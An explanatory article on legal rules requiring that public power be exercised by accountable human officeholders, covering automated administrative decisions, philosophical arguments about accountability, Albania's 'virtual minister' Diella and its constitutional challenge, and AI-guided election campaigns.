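# Requirements that state authority be exercised by accountable human officeholders

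## What does it mean to require a human officeholder?

A human-officeholder requirement is any rule under which only a human being who holds an office may exercise a public power. Some legal systems have written such rules down, but many more have taken them for granted, since until recently only a human being could read an application, weigh it and answer it. Public bodies now leave parts of that work to software. By 2025 one register of algorithmic tools in British administrative decision-making had 55 entries, according to the Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*.

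### How power reaches the official who signs

State authority is the power to make binding decisions about people's rights, duties and benefits, and to back those decisions with force. Unlike a shop, a tax office does not need the agreement of the people it charges. In the Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980), European governments defined the everyday case, the "administrative act", as an individual decision that an authority takes in the exercise of public authority and that directly affects someone's rights, liberties or interests. Building permits, places in public housing, tax bills and passports all fit this definition.

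An office is a public post with powers and duties set by law. The powers belong to the post rather than to the person who holds it, so when a housing officer retires, her past decisions stand and her successor takes over the same powers. An officeholder is anyone elected or appointed to such a post, whether a minister or a clerk in a benefits section.

Officials' powers usually originate in a constitution, which lets a legislature make statutes. The legislature uses a statute to give a minister, an agency or a local council the power to decide a class of cases, and the head of that body assigns the cases to staff. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) describes a starting point of administrative law in the United States: Congress can create agencies and empower them to make rules and decide cases within legal limits. Once a case is decided, somebody sends a letter. Section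 119 of the German tax code, in the English text of *Administrative acts*, requires a written decision to show which authority issued it and to carry the signature or name of the authority's head, a deputy or an appointee. Standard forms and letters that an authority issues with automated mechanisms don't need a name, so a missing signature does not prove that no official decided.

An official who steps outside the powers that came down this route acts unlawfully. Accountability, meaning a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences, runs back along the same route. The clerk answers to a superior, the minister to parliament, and the authority to a court. Whether only human beings can owe such a duty is a question of theory, but *The Administration and You* (2024), the Council of Europe's handbook of administrative law, says that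 machines "cannot be held accountable", so the law should treat a decision that comes out of an algorithmic system as if public officials had made it. This settles who answers for the decision, but not whether the authority may use the system at all.

What the requirement means depends largely on discretion, the legal freedom to choose between several lawful outcomes in a case. A clerk who only checks whether an applicant is over 65 has no discretion, while one who may waive a fee "where fairness requires" has a good deal and is legally expected to use it. Officials fetter their discretion when they unlawfully bind it in advance, for example by applying a rule without looking at the case.

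### Four kinds of rule

Rules that keep public power in human hands come in four kinds, and debates about AI in government often run them together.

Eligibility rules determine who may hold an office. They may require a minimum age, citizenship, an election, an examination or an oath. Software meets none of these conditions, so these rules exclude it even where their drafters never considered software. But eligibility rules alone leave the officeholder free to rely on any tool.

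Delegation rules settle whether a person to whom the law has given a power may pass its exercise to someone or something else. English courts are wary of delegation because the person Parliament chose could use it to avoid responsibility, as the UK Supreme Court justice Philip Sales explained in *AI and Public Law* (2025). Ministers have more freedom to let others act for them. Under the Carltona principle, an official's decision counts as the minister's own because the minister answers for it to Parliament. Sales warned against assuming that either this principle or a statutory permission to delegate to another person extends to an automated system.

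Automation rules govern which decisions an authority may leave entirely to software. They depend on distinguishing a fully automated decision, which is made in an individual case without any human taking part, from an AI-assisted decision, which a human officially takes after receiving a machine's recommendation, score or draft. German law prohibits fully automated administrative acts by default. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, available in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows an authority to issue one only if a legal provision permits it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (roughly, room for official judgement about whether a legal condition holds).

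British data-protection law also used to prohibit wholly automated decisions by default. A public authority that wanted to rely on them needed a specific legal basis, with protections for the people concerned, as Williams showed in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*. Parliament loosened this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate significant decisions subject to restrictions, the main one being on the use of sensitive data such as health records. Parallel provisions for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), took full effect on 5 February 2026.

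The last group of rules covers what the affected person may demand, such as reasons, a hearing or an appeal. For fully automated decisions with significant effects, the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject* requires an organisation to provide information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the outcome. This group also includes the right to a human decision, which is a right to have a person decide the matter or decide it again. These rules let the authority automate first and bring in a person afterwards, so they often help only the people who know about them and have the energy to complain.

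### One refused housing benefit, four ways of deciding

Suppose Anna Reed, a cleaner, asks her town council for housing benefit. An invented statute grants the benefit to tenants who earn less than a fixed limit, and lets the council pay tenants above the limit in cases of exceptional hardship. Reed is slightly over the limit because her employer has just paid her six months of overdue wages at once, and the council refuses her claim.

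**An official decides alone.** A housing officer reads the file and writes the refusal. Reed can ask whether the council properly appointed the officer (eligibility) and authorised the officer to decide such claims (delegation). She can also ask whether the officer considered hardship at all. If the officer routinely turns away everyone above the limit, that is fettering, even though no computer is involved. Rules on automation do not apply. Reed may have fewer procedural rights than she expects. Sales noted that English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, though many statutes do and courts often require reasons as a matter of fairness.

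**An official decides with a score.** The council buys software that rates how likely each claimant is to have misstated her income, and the officer sees Reed's rating beside her file. Delegation rules cause little trouble for this AI-assisted decision as long as the officer really decides. Sales thought the legal power to act may not be a significant issue where AI merely aids an active human decision-taker. The difficulty is instead how much weight the officer gives the score. An officer who uses it for a purpose it wasn't meant for may be relying on an irrelevant consideration, and a court can intervene on that ground.

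Britain has both a reassuring and a worrying example. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, examined the use of algorithms for benefits with a sample of 11 councils, their suppliers and the Department for Work and Pensions. It found no evidence of harm and understood that people were meaningfully involved before any final decision on entitlement, according to UKAuthority's *ICO allays fears over algorithms in benefits claims*. The software mostly saved staff some paperwork. The Home Office's "visa streaming" tool went further and produced risk ratings that, in Sales's account, significantly affected what happened to the applications.

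**An official confirms a draft.** Here the software reads Reed's payslips, works out her income and writes the refusal, and the officer approves it. German municipalities tested something close to this in 20 pilot projects between March and May 2026, using systems that DigitalService's *Agentic AI Hub* describes as meant to "prepare decision proposals". According to *Deutschland kann KI*, a report by the federal digital ministry (BMDS), no pilot issued automated notices or decided cases autonomously, and in the town of Nettetal, where the pilot dealt with applications for housing benefit, a human caseworker kept the final say on every grant. Human checking was needed in at least one pilot, in the district of Borken, where a system that examined the assets of applicants for care funding reached 60% accuracy against a target of more than 90%.

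The legal position of a confirmed draft depends on what the officer does before approving it. Rubber-stamping is formal approval of a machine's output without independent judgement. If Reed's officer does that, the council may have delegated the decision improperly, and it may also have made a fully automated decision without admitting it, since British data-protection law treats a decision as automated when it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives content to the phrase. The reviewer must:

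- assess the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take the relevant data into account.

Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unchecked. Having a human design the system or enter the data is not enough either. These conditions are hard for an officer with a long queue to meet, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available information shows it is wrong, makes them harder. The BMDS report calls for staff training to counter this bias.

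**No official takes part.** Reed uploads her payslips and a refusal arrives a minute later. The rules on automated decisions matter most here. In Germany a computer could apply the income limit by itself if a legal provision allowed it, but it could not lawfully refuse Reed, because the hardship clause leaves the council a choice. In Britain the council would have to tell her about the decision and let her obtain human intervention. If it had relied on medical evidence to assess her hardship, it would also need her explicit consent, unless the law required or authorised the decision and there was a substantial public interest.

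Delegation rules also still apply. A council that satisfies data-protection law must still show that the housing statute lets it decide this way, and Sales expected courts to face the odder question of whether the system's output is legally a "decision" at all. Eligibility rules barely apply, because the head of the housing department still holds the post and nobody claims that the computer does.

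### Fixed rules and learned patterns

So far, the word "software" has covered two different kinds of system. In a fixed-rule system, programmers write every step as an if–then instruction, such as "if income exceeds the limit, refuse." Williams describes such systems as complex but transparent, with the programmers in complete control of the rules. A learning system builds a mathematical model from past examples. When that model has many layers of interconnected nodes, even an expert may struggle to explain why an input led to a particular result.

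Fixed rules are a problem for Reed because they are rigid. If nobody programmed the hardship clause, she cannot get it applied by arguing for it, and the same omission recurs in every similar case. A programmer who turns a vague statutory phrase into a precise test also takes over a choice that the statute left to officials. But anyone with access to the rules can find such mistakes. And applying a simple rule may not even count as a decision by the machine. The ICO's draft guidance gives the example of a payment terminal that rejects a type of card, where the business decided which cards to take and the terminal merely applied that choice. An income limit looks similar, but an evaluation of Reed's likely honesty does not.

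A learning system can respond to many more details of her life, but the council may be unable to tell her which of them counted. The system may also repeat a bias in the older cases. Even its success rate needs interpretation. Williams imagines a program that picks out pictures of suns from a mixture of suns and lightning bolts. It finds only 4 of the 14 suns but correctly rejects 6 of the 9 bolts, a difference that its overall accuracy of 10 out of 23 doesn't show. In a benefits office, the two kinds of error are refusing a deserving tenant and paying an undeserving one. Somebody has to decide which is worse, and that is a political judgement even if it reaches the council as a technical setting. Real products can combine both methods. The Nettetal system, for example, aimed to join fixed-rule workflows with probabilistic AI.

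Most of the rules that govern Reed's case were made before either kind of system was a possible decision-maker. Sales observed that legislators have very often not considered automated decisions even in modern statutes, and not at all in those more than a few years old. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, says in its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) that public law developed to hold human officials to account, and that the question of whether an authority may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function remains unanswered. New Zealand's justice minister ordered a similar review in April 2026, as the country has no overarching law on the subject, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

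An Italian AI law of September 2025 confirmed the older view of technology as a tool for decisions that remain the responsibility of human officials, according to *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, compares eleven legal systems and finds that, despite their differences, a common set of procedural safeguards is emerging, including transparency and participation. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes a much stricter rule. It would reserve to humans every decision that determines fundamental rights, uses coercive power, has irreversible consequences or needs contextual moral judgement, however capable the software. Reed's plea of hardship would probably fall into the last category.

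Critics make three main objections to requiring human officeholders. Some call the requirement unworkable because a modern administration decides far more cases than its officials could study individually. Others argue that a human signature can become a formality, with the official approving whatever the software proposes. The third objection is that requiring only that a human hold office may provide little protection when a few officeholders command many AI systems and no longer need the thousands of subordinates who might once have refused an order.

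## Why is public accountability said to need human officeholders?

The Council of Europe claims that nobody can hold a machine accountable, but lawyers and philosophers disagree about why this is true and what follows from it. Some of their arguments rest on things software does badly, such as noticing exceptional cases, so they weaken as software improves. Others would apply equally to a machine that never made a mistake. A legislature that bans automated refusals because software is unreliable ought to lift the ban when the software becomes reliable, while one that thinks it owes citizens a human decision-maker has no such reason to lift it.

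### Explaining a decision and facing the consequences

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defined accountability narrowly as the duty to answer to a body that can impose consequences, so that researchers could check whether it exists in a given institution. He calls the one who answers the "actor" and the body the "forum", which may be a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. Under this definition, publishing data is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting the public beforehand is not enough either, because accountability concerns what the actor has already done.

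Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union. Applied to software, his definition yields this argument:

1. Anyone who exercises public power must be accountable for it.
2. An accountable actor can explain and justify their conduct, and may face consequences for it.
3. A machine cannot give an account of itself, and it suffers nothing when things go wrong.
4. So a machine should not exercise public power.

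As software improves, the half of the third step that concerns explanation will weaken more than the half that concerns punishment. Software can already write Anna Reed a fluent explanation of why the council refused her housing benefit and answer her questions about it, although critics doubt that such explanations describe what produced the refusal. The council can retrain the system or switch it off, but the system has no salary, reputation or liberty to lose, however accurate it becomes.

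The best reply is that states already act through bodies that nobody can imprison. In Bovens's account, the actor held accountable may be an organisation. He describes four ways for a forum to cope with "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. The forum can hold the organisation itself liable, call its head, who then questions subordinates internally, blame any member for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. At least the first two work for Reed's automated refusal without requiring the computer to feel anything. She can take the council to court, and councillors can summon the head of housing and ask why the system ignores back pay.

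A more cynical reply is that officials rarely suffer personally for bad decisions, so little would be lost by replacing them with software. Bovens can answer that accountability, as he defines it, requires only the possibility of sanctions, including informal ones. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption, and the publicity also wrecked her public image and career. Still, the possibility of sanctions restrains officials only while they believe it is real.

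The argument so far shows that someone must answer for the machine, but not that a person must decide each case. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas tries to establish the second claim in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He accepts that the people who design and adopt a system answer for it, but calls their answerability "distal", or remote. His model is an appeal judge, who commits herself to the law as a standard worth following, to keeping her decisions in line with it, and to this particular judgment as what the law requires. She could have weighed the reasons and declined to make these commitments, so the losing party can treat the judgment as hers and expect her to answer for it.

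In Tasioulas's view, software does not commit itself to the decisions it produces. The people who adopted it owe a general explanation to everyone it affects, but no one takes responsibility for the decision in a particular litigant's case. He thinks that having such a person is valuable even to people who lose. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors.

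Ministers have always answered for thousands of decisions they never saw, but a superior could question the official who made each one. When a refusal is fully automated, there is no such official. How much this matters depends on the decision. Few people care who is responsible for their parking permit, and Tasioulas himself expects the balance of benefits and drawbacks to vary between areas of law.

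### Arguments that better machines would weaken

One argument for human officeholders appeals to equity and mercy. Equity means departing from a rule where applying it would cause an injustice that its makers did not foresee, and mercy means leniency out of compassion. According to this argument, a machine applies its rules even when justice or compassion calls for an exception, so a human being must be able to intervene. Tasioulas recounts a 2019 lecture in which Sales described a widespread perception of AI as "fixed and remorseless". Tasioulas has defended a strong role for both values in earlier articles, but in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* he sets them aside to test AI on consistency, where its prospects look best.

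Not everybody wants officials to have more discretion to depart from rules. Kant thought that courts should not consider equity at all. Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony worry about "noise", meaning unwanted variation between decisions. They cite a study of American asylum applications, randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Tasioulas answers that departing from a rule is noisy only if there is no good reason to do so or if decision-makers fail to track the reasons there are. This is right in principle, but the asylum figures suggest that real decision-makers often fail to track those reasons.

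The weakest premise is that machines are rigid. This is true of a fixed-rule system whose programmers forgot the hardship clause, but much less so of a modern language model, which can detect from Reed's letter that six months of wages arrived at once. If there are objective reasons for making exceptions, as Tasioulas believes, a machine might learn to track them at least as reliably as a tired official, and equity would favour whichever tracks them better.

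Mercy may be harder to delegate to AI. Frank Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, points out that AI lacks the felt, embodied experience that helps a decision-maker understand what a refusal will do to someone. If compassion has to be felt to count as mercy, improving an AI's predictions will not make it merciful.

Pasquale's main subject, though, is reasons. Accountability, he argues, means giving an account of why something happened, and in many cases a human being should work out that account in response to what the applicant has argued. Tasioulas identifies four ways in which automated reasons can fall short:

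- There may be no explanation to give, because the software is a trade secret or because even its makers do not understand it.
- There may be an explanation that only specialists can follow.
- The explanation may not justify anything. One system learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture, which accounts for its answers without making them sound.
- The system may produce a good legal justification that had no influence on the result.

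Engineers could eventually solve all of these problems if they built a system whose results actually depended on the legal reasons it gave. Human judges do not always meet that standard either. Tasioulas considers the objection, pressed by the American law professor Aziz Huq, that human minds are opaque too. He answers that a human judge can at least live up to the ideal, which gives people who come before her something to hope for. This hope is of limited help to someone who has already lost a case for reasons the judge left out of the judgment.

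Juries pose a difficulty for any argument that rests on the need to give reasons. Kristina Stern, who sits on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, notes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that the public accepts juries even though they give no reasons and nobody can test whether they followed the judge's directions. She suggests that the real difficulty with automated decisions may be that they lack the human and moral framework people associate with justice. If so, the objection would apply even to automated decisions that were perfectly explained. Pasquale allows exceptions for simple, low-stakes decisions. A driver filmed passing a red light needs no elaborate reasons for the ticket, and software may process an application for a fishing licence as long as the applicant can appeal to a person reasonably soon and nearby.

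The debate about blame uses terms from the philosopher Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour, and that nobody can fully do this with a machine that keeps changing as it learns. He concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such a machine does, so society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will answer for some of the harms they cause.

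Later writers have disputed how wide this gap is. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), replied that existing ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguished the question of who deserves blame from whether officials can account for what they do, so answering one may leave the other open. Public law is better placed than moral philosophy to deal with the gap, because a court can set aside Reed's refusal without finding anyone at fault, and a council that deploys a system it cannot predict has made a choice it can be asked to defend. More predictable systems would narrow Matthias's gap further.

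### Arguments that would apply to a flawless machine

Much of the literature on automated decisions concerns bias and opacity. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) identifies problems that are likely to persist even after engineers fix both. Several theories of public power, some much older than the technology, also suggest that there are problems beyond bias and opacity.

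In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy as an intricate system of bureaus in which citizens can hold no person or group responsible. She used the traditional definition of tyranny as government that does not have to give an account of itself, and concluded that rule by nobody is the most tyrannical of all because there is nobody whom citizens can ask for an account. A benefits system with no identifiable person behind its decisions would fit her description even if it decided every claim correctly.

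But the bureaucracies Arendt criticized were staffed by people. She objected that responsibility in them could not be traced to anyone, and hiring more officeholders does not necessarily fix that. Reed might get a clearer answer from one named manager of an automated system than from a department of forty clerks.

In *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (2023), the Canadian legal scholar Sancho McCann argues that automation can produce decisions to which no one has committed themselves. The people who design and buy a system settle what a vague rule means but never see its effects on applicants, while front-line staff may leave responsibility to the computer. McCann does not object to automating British Columbia's moose lottery or Vancouver's dog licences, which the city issues to any owner who provides the information and pays. But deciding whether a particular dog is known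 to attack without provocation takes discretion. McCann holds that discretion never lies in an algorithm, and that the people and procedures around the algorithm have to preserve it.

**Role reversal.** Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson built their case for a time when machines outperform human experts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the two American law professors predicted that defences of human judgement based on machine error would wear thin. Their own defence starts from democratic equality:

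1. In a democracy, people who judge others should do so as their equals.
2. Judges and judged are equals only if they could change places, so that the person deciding today might be subject to a similar decision tomorrow.
3. A machine can never change places with a defendant.
4. So a machine should not judge people, however accurate it is.

Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members know that other citizens could one day try them. Tasioulas values something similar, which he calls reciprocity, where officials and citizens use the same capacity for reasoning to guide their conduct by the same law. He accepts that this value shrinks, and may vanish, when decisions systematically depart from the law or the law is grossly unjust. Stern adds that the reasons human judges give in a politicised court may be hard to trust, which could make AI more attractive there, unless the government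 can influence the algorithm too.

In practice, many officials are unlikely ever to trade places with the people whose cases they decide. Where officials must be citizens, an officer who decides asylum claims will not need to make one in that country, and a well-paid judge is unlikely to apply for housing benefit. The role-reversal argument also gives no reason, on its own, to require an officeholder rather than any other human, because an employee of a private contractor is just as exposed to the law as a civil servant.

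In *Reclaiming the Public*, the Israeli legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel try to explain why public office matters by distinguishing acting for people, as parents do for children, from acting in their name. They argue that citizens who live under good laws somebody else made for them are still unfree. They therefore refuse to defend public institutions as more efficient or more loyal, because a private firm or an AI system might one day do better on both counts.

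Dorfman and Harel's argument began with prisons and mercenaries. They argue that punishment expresses a community's condemnation of a crime, so it has to come from the community's own agent, who must defer to the community's judgement instead of following their own. Besides goodwill, deference requires officials to belong to a practice in which they work out together what the public interest demands, and that practice has to stay open to guidance from politicians. A prison company's guard normally meets neither condition. *The Case Against Privatization* distinguishes carrying out the state's order from acting in conformity with it, and even a guard who obeys every instruction does only the second. The German doctrine of the chain of legitimacy reflects a similar concern with tracing official acts back to the people.

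Their chapter *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) extends this to software. Decisions made in the public's name must be transparent and open to challenge and public participation. Dorfman and Harel argue that AI algorithms often fail to meet these requirements and that the cause is "structural, rather than contingent or transitory".

The American law professor Alexander Volokh argues in detail against Dorfman and Harel's theory in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026). He doubts that anyone can act in the name of millions of people who disagree with one another. A friend who picks a present to suit someone's tastes buys it for that person, not in that person's name. Volokh also finds exceptions that are hard to explain under the theory. Dorfman and Harel accept independent agencies as public, even though legislatures design them to be shielded from politicians. Juries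 also exercise state power, but they share no practice with other juries, and a politician who tried to guide one would be tampering with it.

Volokh focuses on a concession by Dorfman and Harel that a private firm's employees could count as public officials if the firm gave up its private aims and deferred to the state. They call this case "fantastic", but Volokh disagrees, because governments can write such duties into a contract or a statute. He thinks critics of privatisation should always imagine a clever privatiser drafting terms to fix the last failure. The Israeli Supreme Court took the opposite view in 2009, when it struck down a law on private prisons. It held that a company's economic motives made the arrangement a violation of human rights even if prisoners received identical treatment.

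Dorfman and Harel's most durable argument for human officeholders is that software takes no part in the shared work of deciding what the public interest demands, which greater accuracy would not change. Their demands for transparency and a chance to challenge decisions are less durable, because engineers and legislatures can do something about both, and AI sometimes meets these demands even though it often fails to. Software meets the condition of political guidance fairly easily, since a minister can have it changed overnight without persuading thousands of officials who might refuse.

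In *The Privatized State* (2020), the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli follows the Kantian tradition in arguing that people are not free if they depend on rules that other private persons make by their own will. In her view, a democratic state ends this dependence by ruling through institutions in which all citizens share. No contract can settle every question in advance, so a state that outsources its work lets private organisations make some of the rules, and the dependence returns. *Democracy Is the Answer to Privatization* (2023), a review of the book in Catalyst, bases the case for public provision on democratic legitimacy as well as on the harm that privatisation does.

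Cordelli does not rely on Dorfman and Harel's account of punishment, which she says has nothing to offer people who think punishment is mainly about rehabilitation or retribution. Some still find her conclusion too sweeping. The philosopher Joseph Heath, in *Debating Privatization*, criticises "industrial strength" Kantian arguments and thinks any reasonable observer will judge privatisations case by case, since some went well and others badly.

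Her argument applies to software when a private company supplies it. No private ruler is involved if a council's own staff write and control a system, but if the council buys it, the supplier's engineers may decide what "exceptional hardship" means. Stern quotes a United Nations special rapporteur, who warned in July 2025 that governments and even private companies could undercut judges' independence by influencing how courts' AI systems are designed and trained. Volokh's remedy would be a stricter contract that lets the council inspect the system and order changes to it. Those rights are of little use if nobody on the council's staff can understand the system.

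## Can a machine be a minister, a legislator or a judge?

Few constitutions explicitly require ministers, legislators or judges to be human, so lawyers infer the requirement from the eligibility rules. Albania's prime minister tested this inference in September 2025 when he presented a computer program as a member of his cabinet. A year later, the country's Constitutional Court concluded that the program held no office.

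### Conditions that exclude software

Under the United States Constitution, the president must be a natural-born citizen, at least 35 years old, who has lived in the country for 14 years. Germany's Basic Law opens the federal presidency to any German who is at least 40 and may vote in parliamentary elections. Albania's constitution, in the Constitute Project's English text, requires the president to be a citizen by birth who has "reached the age of 40" and has lived in the country for the past ten years.

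The word "person" alone would not exclude software, because lawyers use it in two senses. A natural person is a human being. A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, which includes most companies. But nobody thinks a company could sit in Congress, since members must be at least 25 and have been citizens for seven years.

Some of these conditions would exclude software more reliably than others. A program could eventually meet a minimum age requirement. Citizenship often depends on ordinary legislation, and governments sometimes treat it lightly. Saudi Arabia, for example, announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. Where candidates must be entitled to vote, a legislature would have to give software the vote before anyone could elect it. The oath requirement is harder to assess. Software can produce the words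 of an oath, but whether it can bind itself by them depends on the arguments about commitment and accountability that Tasioulas and others have made.

### Albania's minister without an office

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian government's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced it as a cabinet member who was "not physically present". According to Dawn, he promised that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders and that the tenders would be "100-percent corruption-free".

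The legal documents were much more modest, putting a human being in charge of Diella and giving Diella itself no powers. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September appointed Rama as prime minister, and its second article made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A decree of 15 September appointing the rest of the cabinet repeated this, according to JavaNews.al's *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026). The presidency explained that the article gave Rama "a specific function" and that he met the constitutional conditions for it, as Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* reported.

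Rama relied on this arrangement when his new government came before parliament. He gave Diella some of his own speaking time, arguing that the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. The deputies then watched a video of the avatar in traditional costume. The script was a response to critics who had called Diella unconstitutional "because I am not a human being", as quoted in Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament*.

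Article 100 of the constitution does not explicitly require a minister to be a natural person, though lawyers quoted in the press said that it does. Such a requirement would have prevented the president from appointing Diella outright. The article covers how the cabinet, formally the Council of Ministers, takes decisions, and it makes the cabinet's acts valid "when signed by the Prime Minister and the proposing minister". One can infer from the signature requirement that a minister must be human, but this is interpretation.

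Article 103 gives the lawyers better support. It allows "anyone who has the capacity to be a deputy" to become a minister, and the constitution gives the right to be elected to citizens aged 18 or over. Together, these provisions require a minister to be an adult citizen. This is consistent with other provisions, under which ministers swear an oath before the president, may not run profit-making companies and have a deputy's immunity. That immunity is limited. In a February 2026 case about a suspended deputy prime minister, summarised in the Constitutional Court of Albania's *Periodical Bulletin of Decisions* (2026), the judges stressed that a minister remains subject to criminal liability "like any individual".

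Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the two provisions on Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure, given the prime minister a responsibility found in neither the constitution nor any statute, and bypassed the rules for appointing ministers. Outside court, the party's parliamentary leader, Gazment Bardhi, called Diella propaganda, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up in the dock*.

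A majority of the judges rejected the application on 8 October 2026. Their announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), acknowledged that the Court had never dealt with AI before. It laid down that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, and derived this from the rule of law. But the judges then found that they had no basis for reviewing the decrees:

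- The Court can review general rules, but these provisions concerned one man, the prime minister, and created no new powers or structures.
- It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the deputies had not shown that anyone had interfered with a power of their own.
- It can check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but here there was no officeholder to check.

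The full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the Court describing the virtual minister as an AI program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, and concluding that the eligibility rules do not apply to it. Diella was not a ministry either, since it had no organisational structure, property or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

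The majority held that the eligibility rules don't apply to software because software isn't a person. This reasoning is slightly odd, since one might expect the rules to bar software because it cannot satisfy them. The result is the same as long as the program has no powers, since a tool needs no qualifications. But a government can apparently call a program a minister, and present it as one, without any review of its eligibility, provided that the decree leaves a human responsible. Protection against a real transfer of power would have to come from the Court's statement that tools cannot take over public powers, and somebody with standing, perhaps a company that lost a tender, would have to invoke that statement against an actual decision.

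It is unclear whether Diella has made any decisions that such a company could challenge. A month after the announcement, it was still greeting visitors to e-Albania with simple answers, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). According to Ukrainian News' *In Albania, "virtual minister" Diella will "give birth" to 83 AI assistants*, Rama also announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 digital assistants, whose tasks would include telling members of parliament what they had missed while getting coffee.

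The Court described Diella as a tool for processing data in public procurement. Yet in October 2026 the government was still announcing when AI would enter procurement. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as saying that its use would start that autumn. The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gave autumn of the following year as the target. In November, according to 24 ore's *Më pak burokraci*, Diella appeared in a video presenting a reform of centralised purchasing, which is the work of a spokesperson rather than of an official who decides every tender.

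Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built Diella for alleged bid rigging, and Startmag, citing the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, reported that the agency's director and her deputy were under house arrest. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reported that the actress Anila Bisha, who lent the avatar her face and voice, sued the government over their use. She says she agreed to their use only for the e-Albania assistant, but the government disputes this. The bid-rigging allegations are unproven, but they show a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible minister. Officials still have to commission the software, choose its suppliers and control its settings, and any of them can take a bribe.

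### American laws against AI personhood

The Albanian judges relied on general legal principles to find that Diella was not a person. Some American states have denied AI personhood by statute. In 2022, Idaho barred the granting of personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. A Utah law of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, and also covers bodies of water, plants and astronomical objects. The Idaho and Utah laws appear to respond in part to campaigns in several countries for the legal rights of rivers and animals.

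A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood and prevent them from serving as directors or officers of a company.

Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood do less to protect public office than their wording may suggest. Companies have been legal persons for centuries without becoming eligible for election, so recognising an AI system as a person would not have made it eligible to be governor. At most, the laws rule out one step in an argument that an AI system could hold office. In practice, they are more likely to affect liability. Software that is not a person cannot be sued or hold money to pay compensation, so an injured citizen has to pursue the people and organisations behind it.

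### Candidates who promise to follow the software

Victor Miller's 2024 campaign for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, showed how little eligibility rules control what happens after an election. Miller, a library worker, promised to let a chatbot called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) make all the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that a candidate must be a qualified elector and therefore a real person. Local officials let Miller run as himself because he met that requirement. He received 327 votes in the August primary, about 3% of the total, and was eliminated.

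In Britain, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for Parliament in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve" and came last with 179 votes. His avatar was to discuss policy with residents at any hour and turn the conversations into proposals. Human volunteers would then score the proposals, and Endacott would vote in the House of Commons according to the results.

Voters rejected both men, so the legal question did not have to be settled. If either had won, he would have held the office lawfully while promising to let software guide how he used it. That would have reversed the Albanian arrangement, in which the program got the title and a human kept the powers.

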